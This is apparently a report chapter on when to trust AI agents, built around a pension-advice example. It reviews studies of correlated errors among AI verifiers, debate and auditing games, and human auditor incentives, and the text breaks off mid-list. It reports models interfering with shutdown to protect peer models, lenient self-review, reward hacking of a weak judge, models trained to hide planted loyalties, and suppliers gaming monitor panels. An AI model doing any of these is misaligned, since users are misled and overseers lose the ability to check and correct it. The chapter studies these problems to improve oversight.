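Someone deciding whether to trust an agent can often reduce the possible loss more easily than the chance of disloyalty. Suppose the gain from trusting is 100, the chance of disloyalty is 4%, and the loss would be 3,000, which is too much to risk. Adding a second verifier would reduce the chance to 3% and raise the largest loss she could accept to about 3,200. Even an endless chain of verifiers would raise it only to about 3,500. But if she can cut the loss to 1,000, she no longer needs the second verifier.

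Reducing what she entrusts to the agent can make delegation worthwhile only if it shrinks the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If she entrusts only half of her savings to the agent, both fall by half, and a delegation that wasn't worthwhile before still isn't. It is better to remove powers that a loyal agent seldom needs. An agent that chooses a pension fund doesn't need to send money to strangers, so she loses almost nothing by having her bank block such transfers.

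A spending cap works in this way if it covers the total. If the only limit is $200 per payment, a disloyal agent can take $10,000 in 50 payments.

Reversible decisions limit how long a loss can grow. If she leaves the expensive fund after one year, it will have cost her about $2,000 by retirement. If she leaves after five years, the loss will be almost $10,000, and if she stays the full thirty, it will be $56,000. However, she has to notice that something is wrong, and any fee for leaving adds to the loss. A yearly review by an agent from another supplier could help her notice, as long as the same commission hasn't influenced both agents.

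A delay helps with decisions that she can't reverse. If a large transfer becomes final only after thirty days, she or her bank has time to stop it. This is good protection against theft, which is the larger loss and shows up on a statement, but not against an unsuitable guarantee, which will look as reasonable after thirty days as it did on the first.

She could also split the money between four agents from different suppliers. If each has a 4% chance of being disloyal, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to 15%. Her average loss stays the same, because each agent controls only a quarter of the money. But the chance of losing all of it falls from 4% to about one in 390,000, which is worth a great deal to someone who has no other savings. (If all four suppliers have the same owner, it may still be 4%.)

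Or she could divide the task between two agents. One reads her payslips and recommends a fund but can't move money. The other can move money, but only into funds on a public list. Neither can then empty her account, although the first can still influence which fund she chooses.

None of these measures makes the agent more likely to be loyal. They make its loyalty matter less.

### Unknown probabilities and simultaneous betrayals

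The 4% in these examples is an assumption, and in practice she won't have a reliable figure. She doesn't always need one. If the tolerable chance is 36% and she is confident that the true chance is between 1% and 20%, she can delegate. If the tolerable chance is 5%, that range is too wide for her to decide. She could treat 1% and 20% as equally likely and use their average, 10.5%, but then her decision would depend on a number she has more or less made up.

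The probability of disloyalty can also change with the stakes. A supplier that would never risk its reputation for a $200 commission might do so for $20,000. If she raises the cap because the agent has behaved well so far, she may make disloyalty more likely, and she can't tell how much more likely from its behavior under the lower cap.

Suppose a million people use agents like hers, and each stands to lose $2,000. If each agent independently has a 4% chance of being disloyal, about 40,000 users will lose a total of about $80 million. An insurance fund could cover this by charging everyone $80. But if everyone uses the same agent, there is a 4% chance that it betrays them all, at a cost of $2 billion. The expected loss is still $80 a person, but after a betrayal the fund would need 25 times what it had collected.

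The user's chance of betrayal is 4% in both cases, but her loss is likely to be larger if everyone is betrayed at once. The insurance fund may be bankrupt, the courts may take years to reach her claim, and if a million people try to leave the same investment fund at once, she may have to sell at a bad price. Measures that depend on someone else being available to help her, such as a refund or a replacement agent, work least well when everyone needs them at the same time.

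Individual caps also do not limit the supplier's total gain. If every user caps her loss at $1,000, a supplier with a million users can still take $1 billion, which is enough to make waiting for years worthwhile. No single user can change this by being careful. Somebody with power over the whole market would have to limit how many people depend on one agent, or make the supplier set aside enough money to compensate them all.

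## Experiments on whether AI verifiers fail independently

A yearly review by another supplier's agent protects the user only if that agent notices what her own has missed. The benefit of asking several AI verifiers likewise depends on how often they all fail on the same case. Researchers have measured this, mostly with test questions, and found that AI models make the same mistakes much more often than independent verifiers would.

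### What independence would be worth

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each member of a jury is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority verdict approaches certainty as the jury grows. On a yes-or-no question, nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority about 90% of the time.

The user can catch even more disloyal agents if she rejects an agent after a single alarm. If five verifiers each miss 20% of disloyal agents and their errors are independent, all five miss the same agent only 0.03% of the time. But she also rejects more loyal agents. If each verifier wrongly flags 3% of loyal agents, at least one of the five flags 14% of them.

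Now suppose that each verifier still misses 20% of disloyal agents, but that in 5% of cases a shared cause makes all five fail. For instance, they might all have learned from the same articles that a guarantee is always prudent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. About 5% of disloyal agents now get past all five verifiers, over 150 times as many as before, although no single verifier has become worse. The same 5% would get past a hundred verifiers with this blind spot.

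| How she decides | Disloyal agents missed if errors are independent | Disloyal agents missed with the shared blind spot | Loyal agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 7.9% | 0.03% |
| Any alarm from five | 0.03% | 5.0% | 14% |

(The last column assumes that false alarms are independent.)

The blind spot does the most damage when any alarm counts, because that rule relies on one verifier catching what the others miss. Five verifiers with a blind spot are still much better than one. If 10% of agents are disloyal, an agent that passes a single verifier has a 2.2% chance of being disloyal, and one that passes all five has a 0.6% chance. But a user who assumed independence would put the chance after five passes at 0.004%. By the earlier rule for the largest acceptable loss, she would risk over 150 times as much as she should.

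### The effective number of verifiers

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts a panel with correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent verifiers:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

Here k is the number of verifiers, and the mean correlation is the average over all pairs of verifiers. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging k independent estimates divides the variance by k. If the estimates are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number, which is the effective number of verifiers. Five verifiers with a mean correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. However large the panel, its effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the mean correlation, which is 2 in this example.

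The effective number can understate how often a whole panel fails at once. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between any two verifiers is about 0.21, so the five are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. But all five miss the same 5% of disloyal agents, while two independent verifiers would both miss only 4%. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, cite a general result by Chen that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model fails on the same item.

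### Nine judges worth about two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority label as correct.

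Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. Kohli calculated that if their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five models were worth almost 2.0, and at this correlation no panel could exceed 2.6, however large.

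All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than split ones, since the majority was wrong on 37% of the pairs where at least one model disagreed.

Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, and for those the models' shared "mistake" may be a reasonable reading that most people did not choose. But the effective number was still only about 2.7 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test, in which the models had to pick the better of two replies and the correct choice was fixed in advance.

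Shared difficulty doesn't explain much of the correlation either. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs that people had found about equally contentious, and the mean correlation fell to 0.06.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the study's three sets of sentence pairs, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the study counted the majority answer among people as correct even if it was wrong. Sorting sentence pairs also differs greatly from judging a pension agent, and Kohli notes that errors may be more or less correlated on open-ended tasks.

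### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Some of the excess probably comes from the questions, since test writers try to include tempting wrong answers.

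Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and other shared features. In the most striking case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. A user who had both models verify the same work would gain almost nothing from the second.

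The researchers also had some of the models mark the others, using the marker's own answers as the answer key. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any mistake it would have made too. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected their correct answers wherever its own were wrong. A pension verifier that works this way will tend to pass an agent that shares its mistakes, and may flag a loyal agent that is more capable than the verifier.

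In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Two very accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They also counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions accounted for little of this trend.

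In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The researchers don't claim that the resemblance caused the higher scores. To show that, they would have to make a model less similar to its marker without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

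Users may still be better off with more accurate verifiers that fail together. Suppose five new verifiers each miss only 4% of disloyal agents, but always the same 4%. As a panel they miss 4%, slightly less than the five older ones with the 5% blind spot. But one of them would do just as well, so the user would be wasting her money on the other four. (The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so these results can't show whether the trend has continued.)

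### Separate teams, same mistakes

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without communicating, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered their objections.

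The programmers could fail together without copying one another, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of all hidden commissions are easy to find and half are hard, and that each of five verifiers misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each then misses 20% overall. Suppose also that, on any given commission, the verifiers' chances of missing it are independent. Then 0.26% of commissions get past all five, about eight times the 0.03% that a user would calculate from their average miss rate. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained joint failures in this way before the experiment.

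*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed an entry test. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An instruction such as "act in the user's interests" is far more ambiguous than the rules for launching a missile interceptor, so several verifiers could easily misread it the same way.

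Diversity still helped a lot. When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the possible trios never failed.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares the improvement from voting among several programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that the study covered 224 programming problems and twelve models, and that a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the expected improvement. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

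### What might make verifiers more independent

Researchers have tried several remedies, with mixed results.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question or adding randomness to the answers | Measured by Kohli | No real change |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | Measured by Kohli | Effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9 |
| Giving some models' votes more weight | Measured by Kohli | The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independence |
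| Using one model per family | Measured by Kohli | Effective number of 1.9 for seven models |
| Using a different kind of model architecture | Preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues | May not be enough |
| Adding human verifiers | Estimated by Kohli for panels of people only | Higher effective number, but mixed panels not tested |
| Using mechanical checks | Argued by Ghanem | Independent of AI models' habits, but only for the faults they cover |

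Choosing verifiers from different companies did not make them independent in Kohli's study. Each of the three most similar pairs in the panel combined models from different companies, and the closest pair, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60. Ghanem argues that coming from different companies is weak evidence of independence because companies train their models on overlapping public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and test against the same benchmarks.

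Differences introduced early in training seem to help more. Afrin and Shihab cite Eisenstein and colleagues' study of reward models, which score another model's replies during its training. Panels whose members differed before their final stage of training did better than panels whose members differed only in that stage, but all members still missed some of the same faults.

If all the user's verifiers read the same fund brochure, an error in it may mislead all of them, so she could have one work from the regulator's filings instead. A human verifier should also form an opinion before seeing the AI's verdict. Ghanem notes that a person who sees the verdict first may adopt the AI's assumptions, and then their judgments are no longer independent.

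Ghanem also proposes a way to measure whether a verifier is independent of the agent it checks. A tester compares how often the verifier misses the agent's own faults with how often it misses faults planted by someone else. If it misses 50% of the agent's own faults but only 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and a ratio of 1 would indicate independence. A verifier could therefore do well on planted faults and still be bad at checking this particular agent. To calculate the ratio, though, the tester needs some other way to find the agent's own faults.

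Even a good supply of planted cases may be too small to show that a panel almost never fails. A tester would have to see five verifiers catch about 9,400 disloyal agents in a row to be 95% confident that they jointly miss no more than 0.032%, but fewer than 60 to be 95% confident that they miss less than 5%. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software and failures must be extremely rare, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently.

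### Blind spots that a supplier can find

The verifiers' reports alone can't reveal an error that they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for panels that give numerical scores. Suppose five verifiers all give an agent 8 out of 10. The agent might deserve an 8, or it might deserve a 5 and all five overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence or a further assumption. Disagreement reveals the errors that verifiers don't share, but averaging already reduces those.

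Outside evidence might be a set of old cases with known outcomes, or a program that checks an agent's figures against published charges. But the outside source can be wrong, and without further evidence its errors can't be distinguished from a mistake shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two outside sources of different kinds, such as an exact mechanical check and a separate judge.

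A supplier can exploit a shared error without knowing what it is. It can build many versions of its agent, submit them all to the panel and sell the one with the highest score, which will tend to be a version that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the average overrating. This limit grows slowly with the number of versions, doubling as the number rises from ten to ten thousand. Adding verifiers with their own separate errors lowers the limit, but the part due to shared errors remains. Even an honest supplier could end up selling a disloyal agent by choosing the version that scored best.

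A dishonest supplier would do more damage. In the example with five verifiers, the blind spot covers only 5% of disloyal agents because hidden commissions are assumed to occur at random. If a supplier learned that the whole panel approves of any fund with a guarantee, it would put all its commissions on guaranteed funds, and the panel would miss nearly all of them. The experiments on test questions can't measure this danger, because nobody wrote the questions to fool a particular panel. Whoever runs a panel can reduce the danger by limiting how many versions a supplier may submit and by keeping some of the verifiers secret.

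### Leniency that nobody paid for

AI verifiers can also favour an agent without sharing its mistakes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code or take actions such as sending emails, then rate how correct or risky the result was. The models gave some ratings in the same conversation and others in a new one, where the same code or action was presented as a user's submission.

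The models were more lenient towards work that appeared as their own earlier turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed a planted instruction to do something unsafe. In another, a model rated a randomly chosen working piece of code above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

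Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect. The bias was strongest when the model really had written the work and the work appeared in the conversation as its own. A test that uses other people's examples can therefore make a model look like a better judge of its own work than it is. Moving the work to a new conversation largely avoids the problem. If the user wants the same model to review its pension recommendation, she would do better to paste it into a fresh chat than to ask "are you sure?" in the old one, although the verifier would still have all of the agent's blind spots.

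Khullar and colleagues compare this leniency to collusion, but they think it very unlikely that these models were scheming. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports behaviour that looks more deliberate. All the models tested sometimes acted to protect another AI model, for example by introducing errors into their own work or interfering with a shutdown. The researchers had not asked the models to do this and had only told them about past interactions with the other model.

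A verifier with such a tendency might hide a fault if reporting it would get the agent shut down. That would undermine even a panel whose owners had no connection with the supplier, because the supplier wouldn't need to pay anyone. But protecting a model from shutdown is different from concealing a commission from a customer, and the paper's results don't establish how often verifiers would conceal one. A tester could check whether a verifier hides faults to protect an agent by giving it the same faulty agent twice, once with a warning that a bad report would lead to the agent's removal and once without.

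### Shared mistakes and shared paymasters

Two verifiers can share every mistake and still have independent incentives. If five unrelated companies run copies of the same model, all five copies will overlook the same hidden commission, but a supplier that wants to suppress a finding has to bribe five companies. If a single company instead runs five very different models that rarely make the same mistake, it can still sell the supplier passing results from all five.

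The correlation of 0.39 covers only honest mistakes, on questions where no model had anything to gain from a wrong answer. It therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a supplier is to have bought a whole panel, so the user has to investigate incentives separately.

None of the experiments described here varies who pays the verifier. Researchers could adapt the design Salvi and colleagues used with e-books, in which they instructed an AI seller to promote certain titles. They could give the same verifying model the same disloyal agents, tell it in some cases that the supplier is its client and in others that the user is, and compare how many agents it passes. They could repeat this with models from several companies to see whether the models all become lenient in the same cases.

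Such an experiment would show whether a model's verdict shifts to suit whoever appears to be paying. It wouldn't show whether the company running the model would accept a bribe, since the company's managers would decide that.

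## Experiments with competing AI debaters and auditors

Irving and colleagues wanted experiments to test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers have since had strong AI models argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker model, that then picks one of two answers.

For comparison, other judges question a single adviser, a model that argues for only one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in this position. But in most of these experiments, the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half of the time, so this is a weak baseline, and it is harder for a debate to beat a judge deciding alone.

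### Debaters with a text the judge can't see

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People got 60% of the answers right on their own, 78% after questioning a single adviser and 88% with a debate. AI judges got 48%, 54% and 76%.

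Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate also helped all but the weakest AI judge on other reading tasks. But every judge did better with the text itself than with a debate about it. If the user can read the policy's clause on guarantees herself, she should do that first.

Judges with strong opinions are harder to help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of the scientific consensus on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. (This is not the Rahman who proposed planted tests.) Two copies of GPT-4o debated the claims and had reference sources to cite. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

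Most of the harm from the adviser came in sessions where it was wrong and the judge had been right. In about half of those sessions, the judge gave up the correct answer. Debate's advantage over the adviser was clear only for judges with mainstream views. For the sceptics, it was under five percentage points and could have been due to chance.

### Debaters who only reason better

A debater who holds a hidden document can win by producing the right page. The user also needs help with questions she can't answer even with all the documents, such as whether the guarantee is worth its price to her, but the results for those questions are much weaker.

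In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions without any hidden text. The judges again did better with debate than with a single adviser. Debate gave them little or no benefit over answering alone, and the weakest judge did better alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the pension user's situation because it also had human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know much about. Each spoke three times, in at most about 100 words. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

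Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while another group that questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Carro and colleagues take this as support for debate, and it is some support. But the percentages fit groups of only 92 and 80 people, and with so few judges, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. More than half of the debate group's gain only brought it up to that level.

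The difference between 88% and 57.6% accuracy matters a lot to the user. Suppose again that 10% of agents are disloyal, that two debaters argue over whether her agent is disloyal, and that she judges loyal and disloyal agents equally well. If she is right 88% of the time, an agent she clears has a 1.5% chance of being disloyal. If she is right 57.6% of the time, the chance is 7.6%, not much below the 10% she started with. A dispute about a commission in the bank's records is more like the story questions, while one about the value of the guarantee is more like Carro's.

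Her own confidence may be a sign of whether she is right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgements that people had made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, 75% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgements. Just over a quarter of the judgements met that threshold, though, so if she relied on it she would often have to remain undecided.

She could also ask a few friends to read the same arguments and vote. In Carro's study, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when small groups voted, with more weight for confident members. This was the best result for any arrangement with human judges. Discussion after a debate did not improve accuracy further.

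### AI judges and the critics they ignore

Having a third AI system judge the debate for the user would add another verifier to the chain, and the evidence for it is poor. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79%, a drop that chance could only just explain, and a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

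Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge that was alone in having the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while one that was alone in having the wrong answer switched to the correct one 18% of the time. With seven judges drawn from different models, however, minorities gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right.

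Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so it could not earn a high score by approving everything.

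The experiment covered five pairs of debaters and judges. In three pairs, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that had produced the solution. These three included Claude Opus 4.6 debating with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro debating with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. The scores rose mainly because the judges rejected more wrong solutions, and accepting a wrong solution is the kind of error that would cost a pension customer money. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

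In the pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the others, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but checking the critic's claims seems sensible for people too. If a rival agent tells the user that another fund offers the same guarantee for less, she should look up that fund rather than just note that opinions differ.

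Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, and one independent critique helped about as much as a full debate. This suggests that users can already check a recommendation by asking another supplier's agent for objections to it and verifying each one that can be looked up.

### Who argues for the truth

In most of these debates, one debater was assigned the truth. Khan, Rahman and Carro all gave a debater the correct answer and told it to defend that answer, so someone always argued for it, however badly. Users can't count on this in practice, because two verifiers may miss the same error, and then neither will object. Elasky and colleagues allowed their critic to agree with the solution, so their null results may be a better guide to what happens when the second verifier sees no more than the judge does.

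An ordinary adviser also chooses which answer to argue for. In a variation of their 2024 experiment, Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. That answer was correct for 71% to 88% of the questions, depending on the type of task. The judges believed the adviser just as readily when it was wrong. When an opponent attacked its choice, the judges became much better at noticing wrong answers, but somewhat less willing to accept correct ones. A pension user who listens to a critic can therefore expect to turn down some good advice.

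### Persuasion with and without an opponent

More capable verifiers will probably also be more persuasive. Proponents of debate hope this will help the honest side more than the dishonest one.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to sixteen versions of each argument and use the most convincing one. In debates, this helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong answer, and the judges' accuracy rose. With a single adviser, the added persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than correct ones, and accuracy fell.

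Other support for the hope is modest. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that the correct side usually had an advantage, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill when they had no text hidden from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions an experiment in which training debaters against copies of themselves on the same kind of reading questions improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

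Worrying evidence suggests that an AI with no opponent can persuade people better than expert human debaters can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI models with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the political issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

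In a further experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

The models seem to have won because they wrote more. They wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write at human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false.

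Most of these conversations were about political opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong, so they don't measure how often the AI led people to a wrong answer. Five to ten months later, a shift that had averaged 12.9 points had faded to 1.9. That fading is less reassuring for pensions, because a customer only has to stay persuaded until she signs.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that do have correct answers. People answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI model. When people weren't told whether they had been right, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a model that was always right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whether to trust the model,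 and the rates changed to 21% for the wrong model and 67% for the right one.

The pension user is in the group without feedback. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their own position, and someone looking for advice is rarely that confident.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge deciding which solutions to reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. When the model also played a critic that attacked each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up as training continued.

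But in early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words solved this, although it sometimes left the critic too little room to explain its objections. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless somebody restrains them. They report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment the same year, also saw accuracy improve while critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

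Persuasive skill therefore seems to help the honest side when an equally skilled opponent answers each claim and neither side can overload the judge with text. Khan and colleagues also capped each debater's arguments at 150 words. Someone has to set and enforce such limits, and a supplier's own sales agent has no reason to do so.

Another reason for caution is that the companies that built these models had trained them to be honest. Kenton and colleagues noted in 2024 that this may handicap whichever debater has to defend a falsehood. A supplier that wanted to win disputes about its commissions could remove this handicap through further training.

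### Auditors looking for planted faults

The debates were about single answers, but finding out whether an agent is disloyal usually requires investigating the agent itself. Auditing games test how well people and AI systems do this. One team trains a fault into a model, and others try to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks and colleagues introduced a version of this game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), giving the investigators different degrees of access. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that investigators could recover hidden objectives with tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Asking the model directly, as a pension user might when she asks her agent whether it earns a commission, never worked under realistic conditions.

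*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a standard test for automated auditors. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering deference or a geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to confess. They then gave an AI investigator different sets of tools. The most effective sets used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, much as a consumer group might send mystery shoppers with different life stories to a pension agent.

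The investigator's success varied greatly with the method the researchers used to train the behaviour into the model, so an auditor's score on such a test depends partly on the choices of the people who built it. Lamerton and Roger planted loyalties to a particular person in models and found that auditors who could only query the models rarely discovered the loyalty. Auditors who knew whom it favoured did better, but still did not find it often.

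A user can rule out an auditor that misses most of the planted faults. If the auditor finds most of them, the user learns that it can find faults of that kind with that much access to the model, but not how well it would find faults that nobody thought to plant.

Real faults may well be harder to find than those in experiments. A supplier protecting a commission can spend more on hiding a fault than researchers spend on a test, and can check its work against the same auditing tools. The fault may also be unintentional. An agent trained on past sales could have learned to prefer profitable funds, along with plenty of sound advice. But a commission pays only if it changes many recommendations, so an auditor with records of what the agent sold might catch that bias easily and still miss a planted loyalty that affects only rare conversations.

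Public tests also become less informative once auditors can be trained on them. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, which is good for research, but a company could now train its automated auditor on them. A high score would then show only that the auditor recognises the behaviours planted in those models.

None of the experiments described here combines an auditing game with a debate by rewarding rival auditors for refuting each other's findings in front of a layperson. Competition would have to work this way for the pension user. The debate results suggest that she would do best when one auditor had found evidence it could show her, such as two runs of the agent with only the commission changed.

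She would do worst if neither auditor had enough access. If the two rivals can only question the agent, both may find nothing. They would then agree that it is loyal, and she would never hear an argument.

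## Evidence from the auditing of companies by people

Nobody paid the AI debaters and auditors in these experiments, so the results can't show what a verifier does when an honest report would lose it a client. Human auditors often face that choice, and economists have measured how they respond. Changing who paid an auditor changed what the auditor reported, while competition for clients may have made reports less reliable. But researchers could measure this only because they could eventually check the reports against a pollution reading, a default or a collapse. Much of what an AI agent could do to its user would never be discovered that way.

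### Factories that chose their own auditors

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants also paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

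Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
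- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

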